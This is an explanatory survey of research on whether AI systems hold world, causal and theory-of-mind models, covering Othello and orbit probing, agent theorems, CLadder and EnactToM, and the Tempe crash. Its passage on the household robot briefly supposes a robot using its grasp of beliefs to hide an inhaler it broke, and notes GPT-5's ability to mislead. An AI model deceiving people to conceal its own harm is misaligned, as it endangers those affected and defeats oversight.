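The system fails mainly because it misjudges how close an imagined scene is to the goal. A hallway, for example, may look nothing like the kitchen but still be on the way there. When the researchers replaced the system's estimate with the true distance and kept the rest of the planner, it reached 46.5% of the goals 5 to 10 metres away. The system lacks the higher-level planner that LeCun wants for long trips.

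A model can learn what actions do from surprisingly little robot data. After training on ordinary video, V-JEPA 2 needed under 62 hours of robot recordings before it could be used for planning. This supports the optimists, since most of what the model had learned about objects must have come from the video.

A network trained by trial and error in virtual houses, where a wrong turn does no harm, performed best on distant goals without planning in this way. It reached 25.2% of the goals 5 to 10 metres away and 21.3% of the farthest ones.

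## What current systems get right and wrong about people

Models do much better with written stories about people than with the pictures of people in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*. Researchers have argued since 2023 about what the models' success with stories means.

In February of that year Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford University, reported that language models could pass false-belief tests about as well as nine-year-olds. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) describes the two kinds of new stories he had written. In the first, someone moves an object while another person is away, as in the story about Maxi. In the second, a character finds a closed container with the wrong label. Sam, for example, finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and can't see inside, so she should believe it contains chocolate.

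*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) kept the story but made the bag transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn inside even though the bag is labeled chocolate. GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed the bag was full of chocolate. Other small changes to Kosinski's stories also led to wrong answers. His stories were new, but their form was decades old, so a network could have learned from other examples that a character who reads a wrong label ends up with a wrong belief.

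The transparent bag may not be a pure test of theory of mind, though. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) altered the story one step at a time to find out which inference the models were missing. The models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it, which requires knowledge about bags and eyesight as much as about beliefs.

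Kosinski used a stricter test in the version he published in 2024. He gave 11 models 40 tasks, each including matched stories where the character's belief was true. A model solved a task only if it got every version right. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, think researchers disagree about theory of mind in these models partly because they are asking different questions. Some ask whether models behave as people do, and others ask whether models use the same kind of computation as people. Ullman had argued in 2023 that a few striking failures should count for more than a high average score. That makes sense for judging how a model reaches its answers. For predicting how often it will be wrong, the average matters too, provided the test stories resemble the situations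 in which the model will be used.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B with people on a wider range of tests. The people and all three models did almost perfectly on standard false-belief stories. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony and understanding hints, such as a remark about the heat meant as a request to open a window.

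The exception was the faux pas test, in which someone says something hurtful by accident. For example, a guest might call the curtains horrible without knowing that her host has just bought them. GPT-4 did badly at judging whether the speaker knew, while LLaMA2-70B did at least as well as people. Further tests largely reversed that impression. LLaMA2-70B seemed biased towards answering that speakers didn't know, whereas GPT-4 could identify the likelier answer but tended not to commit to it.

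### The word "thinks"

Outsiders cannot check what text GPT-4 was trained on, so two research teams studied open models instead in 2026. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open models on 192 short passages, 16 versions of each of 12 stories. In some versions a character sees someone move an object, and in others he doesn't. The passage ends with either "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the". The order in which the passage mentions the two places also varies.

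Trott and colleagues did not put a question to the models in their main test. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the two places as the next word:

log odds = log P(first place) − log P(second place)

The result should be positive if John missed the move and negative if he saw it. What John had seen reliably shifted the result in the right direction in 14 of the 41 models (34%). The models averaged 56.4% correct and the best scored 74.5%, where guessing would score 50%. The 613 adults in an earlier experiment scored 82.7%. Models ten times larger tended to score about eight points higher. The leading commercial models are probably much bigger than the largest one tested, which had 32 billion parameters, so these scores are weak evidence of how well they would do.

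Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave the same passages to 17 open models and found that their answers depended heavily on one verb. The clearest results come from OLMo 2, because its training text is public and the researchers could confirm that it did not contain the passages. The table shows how often the largest version of OLMo 2 answered correctly at the end of its main training.

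| How the passage ends | John missed the move | John saw the move |
|---|---|---|
| "goes to get the book from the" | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| "thinks the book is in the" | 97.9% | 35.4% |

This model would have looked almost perfect on a test that used only false beliefs and the word "thinks". But its average over both situations was 66.7% with "thinks" and 79.2% without it. On the "thinks" passages, a smaller version with 13 billion adjustable values scored 93.8% in one situation and 18.8% in the other. Its average of 56.3% is only slightly better than a program would score by always naming the first hiding place.

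This is probably because English speakers tend to say "knows" about a true belief and "thinks" about one that may be false. A network trained on their text would learn that "thinks" often signals a mistake. Trott and colleagues found the same bias in people, at a strength within the range they measured in models.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tested this explanation by changing a model's internal activity. They recorded the activity for passages with and without "thinks", took the difference, and added it while the model processed a passage without the word. The model then made fewer mistakes about false beliefs and more about true ones, as if the word had been there. Training to follow instructions made models somewhat less sensitive to the wording, but training to reason made them more sensitive.

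The verb can't explain all of the results, because the largest OLMo 2 model was right well over half the time without it, whether or not John had seen the move. A fixed preference for one hiding place could not produce that accuracy in both cases.

### Beliefs, photographs and what people mean

A model with a general grasp of people should be able to do more than predict where they will look for things. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) compared 48 open models on theory of mind and on pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. The correlation between the two scores was 0.68, which means that either score statistically accounts for a little under half (about 0.46) of the variation in the other. Theory-of-mind scores also predicted pragmatics scores better than tests of general language ability did.

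Tsvilodub and colleagues then tested whether theory of mind and pragmatics rely on the same units in 20 of the models. They identified the units that responded differently to stories that require thinking about minds than to similar stories that don't, and set those units to zero. Scores on both theory of mind and pragmatics fell, by slightly more than when the researchers zeroed an equal number of unresponsive units. Scores on grammar and simple inference did not reliably fall. But scores on keeping track of which object is where also fell in the models they checked, which suggests that some of what theory of mind and pragmatics share has nothing to do with minds.

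Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, found something similar in Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba. Some of its components track whether a description matches the current state of the world. These components behave much the same way whether Maxi's belief or a photograph is out of date. A photograph has no mind, so a sceptic can say that the model passes the test without a theory of mind. But beliefs can also go out of date, and a general mechanism for detecting this would be useful to an agent. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has machinery specifically for beliefs.

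### Choosing the same word

Those tests mostly measure literal theory of mind, the ability to answer questions about beliefs. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tests functional theory of mind, the ability to use an understanding of those beliefs to act well. It uses a game based on Schelling points, which are choices that people converge on without talking to each other.

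In one game, two copies of a model see the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches", and they win if they choose the same word. One copy has the role of a tailor and the other of a surgeon. The best choice depends on what each player knows.

| What the players know | Expected choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's job | Stitches | Both jobs involve them |
| Only the tailor knows the other's job | Scalpel | The surgeon has only her own job to go on, and the tailor can work that out |
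| Neither knows the other's job | Bicycle | It is the only word unrelated to either job |

Rocca and colleagues ran 1,260 games with 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of them, made the expected choice almost every time in the first two situations. In the third, it struggled unless the prompt told it to consider what the other player knew. Most of the other models were small, and in the second situation they typically made the expected choice in 20% to 30% of games. Two players choosing at random would both pick "scalpel" in about 6% of games.

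A common mistake was to treat private knowledge as shared. For example, the tailor chose "fabric" although the surgeon had no reason to choose it. In many other games, the models correctly described what each player knew but still failed to choose the same word.

The test has only ten sets of words, and no people have played it. The expected choices come from the researchers' own reasoning. Two people who knew nothing about each other might not both pick the bicycle, so the third situation is weaker evidence against the models than the second.

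### Arranging what someone believes

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reverses the false-belief test. The model has to give someone a particular belief by moving people and objects between rooms. In one example, Olivia must end up in the cafeteria believing that the laptop is in the break room when it is really in reception. The solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and only then take the laptop to reception.

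Six models attempted 600 such tasks, 440 of which involved at least one false belief. Forty people each did a share of the same tasks, on a screen where they could drag the characters around. Each task also had a question-and-answer version, in which the model read a story with the same outcome and had to answer every question about it correctly. The table shows the results for false beliefs.

| | Answered every question | Brought about the beliefs |
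|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| People | Not tested | 54.8% |

Two small, older models brought about almost none of the beliefs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at answering questions but the worst of the four larger models at acting, so its answers would have been a poor reason to choose it for a task that required acting.

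Planning accounts for some of the difference between the columns. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on only about 69% of the tasks in which every belief was true, even though these tasks do not require hiding anything. GPT-5 succeeded on 87.5% of them and people on 89.4%, so GPT-5 did better than people only at creating false beliefs.

The human score is a modest standard. The participants were paid online workers who had one attempt at each task and had to accept unusual rules, such as that characters go wherever they are sent and never assume anything. But people were more consistent than the larger models when the setting of the tasks changed, for example from a hotel to a military base. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 had already closed the gap between answering and acting on this test.

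### Agents with secrets

A much-cited result from *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) suggests the opposite. The study placed teams of usually two or three agents in a simulated house. Each agent has private information, such as which cabinet an object belongs in, is barred from some rooms, and can send only a few messages, sometimes only to certain partners. The team completes a task if everything in the house ends up as it should. Afterwards, each agent answers questions about its partners, such as what one of them would say about whether a cabinet is open. Each task therefore yields a functional score, based on whether the team completes it, and a literal score, based on the agents' answers.

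Juneja and colleagues write K for "knows that". Let φ stand for "the bowl is on the table". Agent 1 puts the bowl there and sees it, so

K₁(φ)

Agent 1 then sends a message to agent 0, who is in another room, that the bowl is on the table:

K₀(φ)

Both agents now know where the bowl is. A goal can also require agent 0 to know that agent 1 knows:

K₀(K₁(φ))

Agent 0 might need to know whether agent 1 knows where the bowl is, to decide whether agent 1 still has to be told. The software that checks whether a task can be solved requires a second message for this, in which agent 1 reports its own knowledge. A person would not need that message, since anyone who tells you where the bowl is presumably knows. The tasks nest knowledge up to three levels deep, as in "A knows that B knows that C knows." These knowledge goals are used only for the belief questions, and a team can complete the task without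 meeting them.

An agent might fail a task because it cannot find the fridge. To rule this out, Juneja and colleagues ran each task with all secret information shared and kept only the tasks that the agents then completed. Without this check, 51% of the tasks were impossible even with full information.

On the harder of two sets of tasks, none of the seven models completed the same task in all three runs. They averaged 45.0% on the belief questions. Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination over which agent had what information. In one, agent 0 had the number of the kitchen cabinet where a picture frame belonged but was barred from the kitchen. While it spent 15 turns on other jobs, agent 1 guessed a cabinet and agent 2 put the frame there. When agent 0 sent the correct number, the others had no messages left and the run was about to end.

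### How much the zero proves

The 0% and 45% figures use different standards, because the first requires success on all three attempts and the second is an average over single attempts. On single attempts, the models completed an average of 5.2% of the hard tasks. They answered the belief questions correctly on all three attempts for 16.4% of tasks. The fair comparisons are therefore 5% with 45%, or 0% with 16%, and the gap is large in both.

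The next table gives the single-attempt scores for both sets of tasks.

| Model | Standard: tasks completed | Standard: belief questions | Hard: tasks completed | Hard: belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
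| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |

On the standard tasks, there was almost no gap on average between how well the seven models acted and how well they answered questions about beliefs. They completed 18.7% of tasks and got 19.1% of the belief questions right, and the two Gemini models did better at acting than at answering. On the hard tasks, the models completed a smaller share of tasks, but their scores on belief questions more than doubled. The belief questions on the hard tasks must have been easier for the models, which explains part of the gap there.

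Juneja and colleagues also had an AI agent write new tasks using earlier ones as examples. For the hard set, 90% of those examples were tasks that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet or DeepSeek-v3.2 had failed, compared with 80% for the standard set. According to an appendix, a new task normally passed the check only if a model failed it with the secrets kept private. Selecting tasks that models fail is a good way to find weaknesses, but it can't show how often an agent in an ordinary house would run into them.

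The task sets are also small. Juneja and colleagues describe sets of 150 tasks, but their reported percentages fit 40 tasks per set. By the 3/n rule, no successes in 40 tasks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7.5%. Three of the models, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-v3.2, had incomplete runs, and the missing attempts counted as failures. That may be why DeepSeek-v3.2 did better on the hard tasks than on the standard ones.

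In a further experiment, the private information could include advice on whom to tell what, and the average success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%. Deciding what to pass on is therefore difficult for these agents. But they still failed more than half the time with the advice, so other difficulties must matter too.

EnactToM has no human score for comparison. People completed only 54.8% of the false-belief tasks in Slater and colleagues' test, and they might also struggle to complete an EnactToM task three times in a row with one message each. The results also predate Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. EnactToM is good evidence that models from before mid-2026 often failed to tell a partner something the partner needed to know. It is much weaker evidence of a general gap between stating what someone believes and using that knowledge, especially since GPT-5 didn't show this gap when it had to arrange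 what Olivia believed.

### What an instruction leaves unsaid

Agents that work for people need theory of mind to understand instructions, because people leave out whatever they take to be obvious. Suppose someone tells a household robot to clear the bathroom shelf before her parents arrive. She wants it to put things away, not throw them out. She hasn't mentioned her flatmate's asthma inhaler, which should stay where the flatmate can find it.

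If the robot moves the inhaler to a drawer while the flatmate is out, it has done what Maxi's mother did with the chocolate. The flatmate still believes the inhaler is on the shelf, and she may reach for it there when she can't breathe. To avoid harming her, the robot has to predict that moving the inhaler will make her belief false. Then it can leave the inhaler on the shelf or tell her about the drawer.

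GPT-4's skill with hints suggests that by 2024 language models were already good at working out what a speaker means, at least in short written stories. Spotting the inhaler on a cluttered shelf is harder for them. A robot might also fail to tell the flatmate in time, as the agent with the cabinet number failed to tell its partners. However, a real robot would rarely be limited to one message, and it could ask before moving anything. GPT-4's reluctance to commit to an answer in the faux pas test would be useful in a robot if it led to a question, but people would soon switch off a robot that asked about every bottle on the shelf.

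A robot that understands what the flatmate believes will not necessarily protect her. If it had broken the inhaler, it could use that understanding to hide it where she wouldn't look. Slater and colleagues told the models which beliefs to create, so GPT-5's 79.5% measures its ability to mislead people, not its inclination to do so.

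## Whether trained networks contain causal and world models

A network can answer correctly by using a model of the situation or by relying on many shortcuts, and its test scores rarely show which. Researchers have therefore studied small networks in worlds so simple that the contents of a correct model are known exactly.

### A board inside a network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs turns them over, so one move can change squares some distance away. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict a legal next move using only lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board.

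They then used a method called probing. While a network processes a game, its internal activity is a long list of numbers, a₁, a₂ and so on. A probe is a much simpler program that learns to work out some fact about the game from those numbers, such as whether a particular square holds a disc. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

and answers yes if the score is high enough. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, recount that researchers could recover the whole board from the Othello network with probes this simple.

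*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) points out that many different descriptions of a game may be readable from the same network activity, and a probe can't show which of them affects the network's predictions. Probe results also depend on what the researcher looks for. Neel Nanda and colleagues got different results when they looked for black and white discs than when they looked for the current player's discs.

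Li and colleagues got around this problem by editing the network's activity so that a probe would read a different board. The network's predicted moves changed to suit the new board, even when it was unlike any board from training. This shows that something close to the board was affecting the predictions, and it is much better evidence than reading the activity alone, for the same reason that Pearl prefers intervention to observation.

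The network's internal board may still be patchy. A later analysis, which Vafa and colleagues cite, found that an Othello network used a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules that each cover a few situations. That is compatible with the editing result, because many local rules can together produce the right board in most games and the wrong one in unusual games.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

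In the 17th century Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to tides and falling apples:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned Newton's law of gravitation.

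Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the positions of the planets at regular intervals. A transformer with 109 million adjustable values learned to predict each position from the earlier ones. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions (an R² above 0.9999).

Vafa and colleagues then trained the same network a little further to predict forces. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points on our solar system's orbits and had it predict the rest. It did poorly. A very simple program that received the true masses, positions and velocities did well with the same 1%, so the data do not explain the network's failure.

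In a larger version, the network learned to predict the strength of the force across thousands of simulated systems, and another program searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which doesn't mention distance. The cosine of a number between −1 and 1 is always between 0.54 and 1, so under this formula the strongest force is less than twice the weakest. The simulated orbits ranged from about 0.3 to 42 times the size of the Earth's. Under Newton's law, a planet at the near end of that range feels (42/0.3)² = 19,600 times the force it would feel at the far end.

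A search program returns its best attempt at a formula even when the predictions follow no simple rule, so these formulas do not prove that the network had learned five strange laws of gravity. But if it had learned the correct law, the search should have found it every time, as it did for the program that received the true masses and positions.

### Which situations a network treats as the same

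The force experiment is one case of a more general test, which Vafa and colleagues call an inductive bias probe. A few examples usually fit many patterns, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some of those patterns rather than others. A learner with a world model should generalise from one situation to another according to that model.

For Othello, the researchers randomly labeled every board 0 or 1. They trained a network further on 100 sequences of moves, each with the label of the board it leads to, and then had it label other sequences. They repeated this 100 times with new random labels. The labels the network gave show which sequences it treats as alike.

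Suppose there are four sequences. Sequences 1 and 2 contain the same moves in a different order and lead to board A, while 3 and 4 lead to board B. Sequences 1 and 3 end with the same move, and so do 2 and 4. Board A is labeled 1 and board B is labeled 0. The table shows what three invented networks would answer.

| The network goes by | Seq. 1 (A) | Seq. 2 (A) | Seq. 3 (B) | Seq. 4 (B) | Pairs with the same board that get the same answer | Pairs with different boards that get different answers |
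|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The board | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| The last move | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |

The column for pairs with the same board measures how well a network respects states, and the last column measures how well it distinguishes them. Both measures are necessary because a network that gives every sequence the same answer respects states perfectly but distinguishes none of them. Vafa and colleagues average over all the rounds and rescale the results so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

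The transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for respecting states (treating equal boards alike) and 0.62 for distinguishing them (telling different boards apart). The same network without Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training made it no better at respecting states and worse at distinguishing them. Four other kinds of network got better at respecting states with training, but they also got worse at distinguishing them.

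Vafa and colleagues explain this convincingly. Two different boards can allow the same next moves, and a network that only has to predict legal moves can treat those boards as identical without making worse predictions. When they trained networks to write out the whole board, the networks often got the board wrong in ways that left the legal moves correct. This illustrates the gap in the optimists' argument from prediction, since training favours a model of the world only to the extent that it improves the predictions.

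Networks that did better on the two measures were also better at learning new tasks that depend on the board, such as identifying which colour has more discs.

### A shorter memory

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the orbit result to choices in the experiment rather than to a limitation of transformers in general. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis of space into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, like a word. The network therefore began training with no information about which bins were next to each other, and it never fully learned their order. When Liu and colleagues probed the trained network for the position of each bin, R² was only 0.86. Without accurate positions, the network can't compute the distance r, or the force, which depends on r.

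Liu and colleagues found that giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers worked better than sorting them into bins, provided they added the right amount of random noise to the past positions during training. Vafa and colleagues had tried ordinary numbers and found that they worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues think this happened because the network feeds each prediction back in to make the next, so small errors build up until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Training with noise taught the network to recover from its own errors.

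Even then, the network learned Kepler's method instead of Newton's. It could see up to 100 past positions, and it used them to fit an ellipse and continue the curve. So Liu and colleagues cut its memory to two positions. Over a short interval Δt, Newtonian mechanics gives

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Two past positions are enough for the network to extend the path in a straight line at the same speed. To predict how the path bends, it has to work out the pull of gravity at that point. Fitting an ellipse instead is much harder with only two positions.

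| Positions the network can see | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Transformers can learn to represent Newtonian forces if their inputs and memory suit the problem, so the failure was not inherent to the architecture.

This reply has limits. Liu and colleagues used probes, which showed that the force could be read from the network, but not that the network used it. Their task was also easier, with one planet at a time and a sun whose pull never varied, so the network had no masses to work out. They chose a memory of two positions because they already knew what kind of law they were looking for, whereas someone training a network on traffic or battlefields has no such law to guide the design.

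The network with the longer memory also predicted orbits more accurately, because an error in a single position affected its predictions less. A developer choosing between the two networks by test score would have picked the one with Kepler's model. Liu and colleagues suspect that the Newtonian network would cope better with unfamiliar situations. This is plausible, but their experiments did not test it.

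These networks are small and learned from coordinates alone, whereas a leading language model of 2026 was trained on text that states Newton's law thousands of times and can apply the law to a stated problem. The experiments show that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a correct world model, but they can't show how often large models lack one.

### What a reliable agent must have learned

Another approach is to prove that some kinds of competence require a model, as Richens and Everitt did for causal models. Their theorem applies to an agent that makes near-best decisions however its environment changes, provided someone tells it what has changed. The changes must include every local change to any variable in the environment, such as fixing its value. The agent's decisions alone are then enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects its success. The errors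 in this model shrink to zero as the decisions approach the best possible, though weak causal links may be missing until then.

The asthma rule illustrates why. If a hospital stopped sending pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, a program would have to raise its estimate of their risk by the right amount to stay accurate, and to do that it must have learned how intensive care affects their risk. Richens and Everitt give a similar example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment.

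The proof covers only decisions that don't themselves alter the environment, such as diagnoses. Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to agents whose actions change the environment, which would include a driverless car.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents that do act on their surroundings and pursue goals with many steps. Suppose a hospital robot's badge opens a ward door with probability 0.9. A tester gives the robot a choice between two goals. It can turn left and then have the door open at most k times in the next 100 tries, or turn right and then have it open more than k times. A competent robot chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve. The tester starts with k = 0 and raises k by one each time. The robot turns right at first and switches to left when k reaches about 90, so the tester can infer from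 its choices that the door opens about 90% of the time.

Let n be the largest number of steps in the goals, and suppose that the robot's chance of reaching any such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The estimate P̂ that the tester recovers then satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.9, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this gives

√( 0.18 / 90 ) ≈ 0.045

so the tester learns the door's probability to within 4.5 percentage points. Halving the error takes goals about four times as long. Even a robot with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible robot, has to have learned P to within about 13 points.

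The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If a trolley pushed round a blind corner hits someone with probability 0.001, the same n and δ allow an error of up to 0.0047, almost five times that probability. The robot would have to be competent at goals of more than 2,200 steps to bring this bound down to 0.001. A robot could therefore do most long hospital tasks well without having learned how dangerous the corner is.

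Short-sighted agents, which only have to get the next step right, are also an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of even a perfect short-sighted agent may reveal nothing about the probabilities. Such an agent can pick the better of two doors without estimating how often either one opens.

### How far the theorems reach

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees everything relevant, that the rules of its world never change, and that it can get from any situation to any other. The last condition excludes irreversible events, such as a death.

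Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents that didn't meet the theorem's main condition. In random environments with 20 situations and five possible actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the formula gave no guarantee of the recovered models' accuracy. The models were still fairly accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the goals got longer, at about the rate the theorem would predict.

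Several researchers have since relaxed the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything, as long as δ is below one half. Cifuentes notes that the goals refer to the true state of the world, so an agent could reach one without being able to tell that it had. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it might not need to know the underlying world.

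*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that agents do well on average, which is much more realistic. It also shows that such competence reveals what an action would do, the middle level of Pearl's ladder, but not, in general, what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. This kind of proof therefore has the same limit as the drug trial in which half of each group recovered.

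Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that the original condition is too strong for real agents. They proved that an imperfect agent of a simple kind, one that considers only its present situation and its goal, can't stay within any fixed failure rate once goals become long enough. They would rather certify an agent's model piece by piece, for the steps a task depends on. With the door's figures from above, their formula gives

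1/(2 × 102 × 0.8) + (0.1/0.8) × 0.09 ≈ 0.017

or 1.7 points instead of 4.5. However, their procedure compares the agent's choices with the true probability, so the tester has to know that already. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, likewise argue for partial models, and they used such models to make planning more efficient in tabletop robot tasks.

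Competence at new goals is also weaker evidence of causal knowledge than competence in new surroundings. An agent that can see a barometer but never touch it can plan perfectly without learning whether the needle affects the weather or the reverse, because the two always change together. It would need to know only if someone bent the needle. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than reaching new goals in the same one. A self-driving car that can reach any address in Phoenix may therefore lack some of the causal knowledge it would need in Oslo.

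The theorems support both Pearl's claim that an agent can't handle every change without causal knowledge and the optimists' claim that training for broad competence pushes a system towards acquiring it. But the proofs apply only to agents that meet their conditions, and nobody has shown that any current system does. The planner in simulated houses that reached most nearby goals and none of the farthest ones clearly doesn't meet them. It may still have a world model, since a system can have a good model and plan badly with it.

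The proofs also reveal little about a system's internals. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the tester recovers a model implied by competent behaviour, and that this doesn't establish how, or whether, the agent represents that model. The theorems are of limited practical use to engineers who care about tested reliability, because a tester would first have to establish that the agent is reliable across a huge range of changes, which is what the engineers wanted to know.

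### Causal questions for language models

Researchers can also give language models causal problems to solve. Zhijing Jin and colleagues introduced two well-known tests in 2023. In one, Corr2Cause, a model reads which variables are correlated and has to say whether a causal claim follows. For example, suppose rain and sprinkler use are uncorrelated, but each is correlated with wet grass. If there are no hidden causes, wet grass can't be the cause of either. Language models of the time did little better than guessing on this test.

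CLadder has yes-or-no questions from all three levels of Pearl's ladder. A program generates each question from a causal diagram and a set of probabilities and works out the correct answer. Early models scored slightly above chance. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026, models that reason before answering were regularly scoring over 90%.

Clarke and colleagues argue that this rise is weak evidence of causal reasoning. Many CLadder questions give the probability of an outcome with and without some action, then ask whether the action makes the outcome more likely. A program can get almost all of these right by checking which number is bigger. This shortcut would fail on Bareinboim and colleagues' drug example, where the patients who took the drug did better but giving it to everyone would have caused more deaths. It would also fail on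 a test with many such reversals, but CLadder evidently has few.

To test how well shortcuts work, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple statistical method, on superficial features of the questions. It averaged 87%. Four open language models that had probably never seen CLadder scored 52% to 64% before training on it. They all scored above 80% after training on 2,000 examples and above 94% after 16,000. The commercial models may have learned from copies of CLadder online, though only their developers could confirm it.

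They also deleted the background conditions and the causal diagram, without which the questions have no definite answer. The scores of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. This is strong evidence against the test, but it is weaker evidence against the models because a good causal reasoner who had to answer yes or no without the diagram would probably also go by the bigger number, which is usually right on CLadder. They also found that models with high CLadder scores did no better than chance on CounterBench, a test with similar questions, which is stronger evidence against the models.

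In 2023, Matej Zečević and colleagues called language models "causal parrots". They argued that a model can repeat causal facts that people have written down without being able to work out new ones. Pearl takes a similar view. The natural way to test this is to give models causal problems that nobody has written about.

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) generates such problems. Each has an invented story, a table of data and a question, and the model works as an agent that can write and run programs. In one story, a subsidy leads farmers to irrigate their fields, and irrigation causes erosion. Permeable soil makes irrigation more likely but reduces erosion, and permeability hasn't been measured. The model therefore can't estimate irrigation's effect on erosion by simply comparing irrigated fields with dry ones. Some questions can't be answered from the data, and the correct response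 is to decline.

GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1% of the tasks with a right-or-wrong answer, compared with 81.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 81.0% for GPT-5.5. There were only about 34 of these tasks, so its lead over GPT-5.5 was about five tasks. But it took the exam three times and passed 94.1% of these tasks every time, so luck probably doesn't explain the lead. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra at estimating the size of an effect.

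A model that only parroted its training text would not do this well on invented stories, unless the program that generated them left shortcuts like those in CLadder. The results held up when Leban and colleagues changed the stories and variable names, but that wouldn't expose a shortcut in the structure of the questions. Training a random forest on the questions would be a useful check for such a shortcut.

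The stories also state what causes what. GPT-6 Astra's score is therefore evidence that it can reason from a causal model someone has given it, just as it can solve a physics problem that lists the relevant objects. Pearl's proposed test was harder because the system would have to work out the causes itself.

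## Whether missing common sense causes failures in civilian use

Driverless cars are the best place to look for harm from missing common sense, because US companies have to report their crashes and the cars record what their software was doing. Two accidents, in Tempe, Arizona, and in San Francisco, helped end the driverless programmes of the companies involved. In both, the software seemed to lack knowledge that any adult has.

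### A woman pushing a bicycle

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a lit road in Tempe, away from any crossing. A Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software hit her at 39 mph and killed her. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, includes the software's record of the last few seconds before the crash.

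| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
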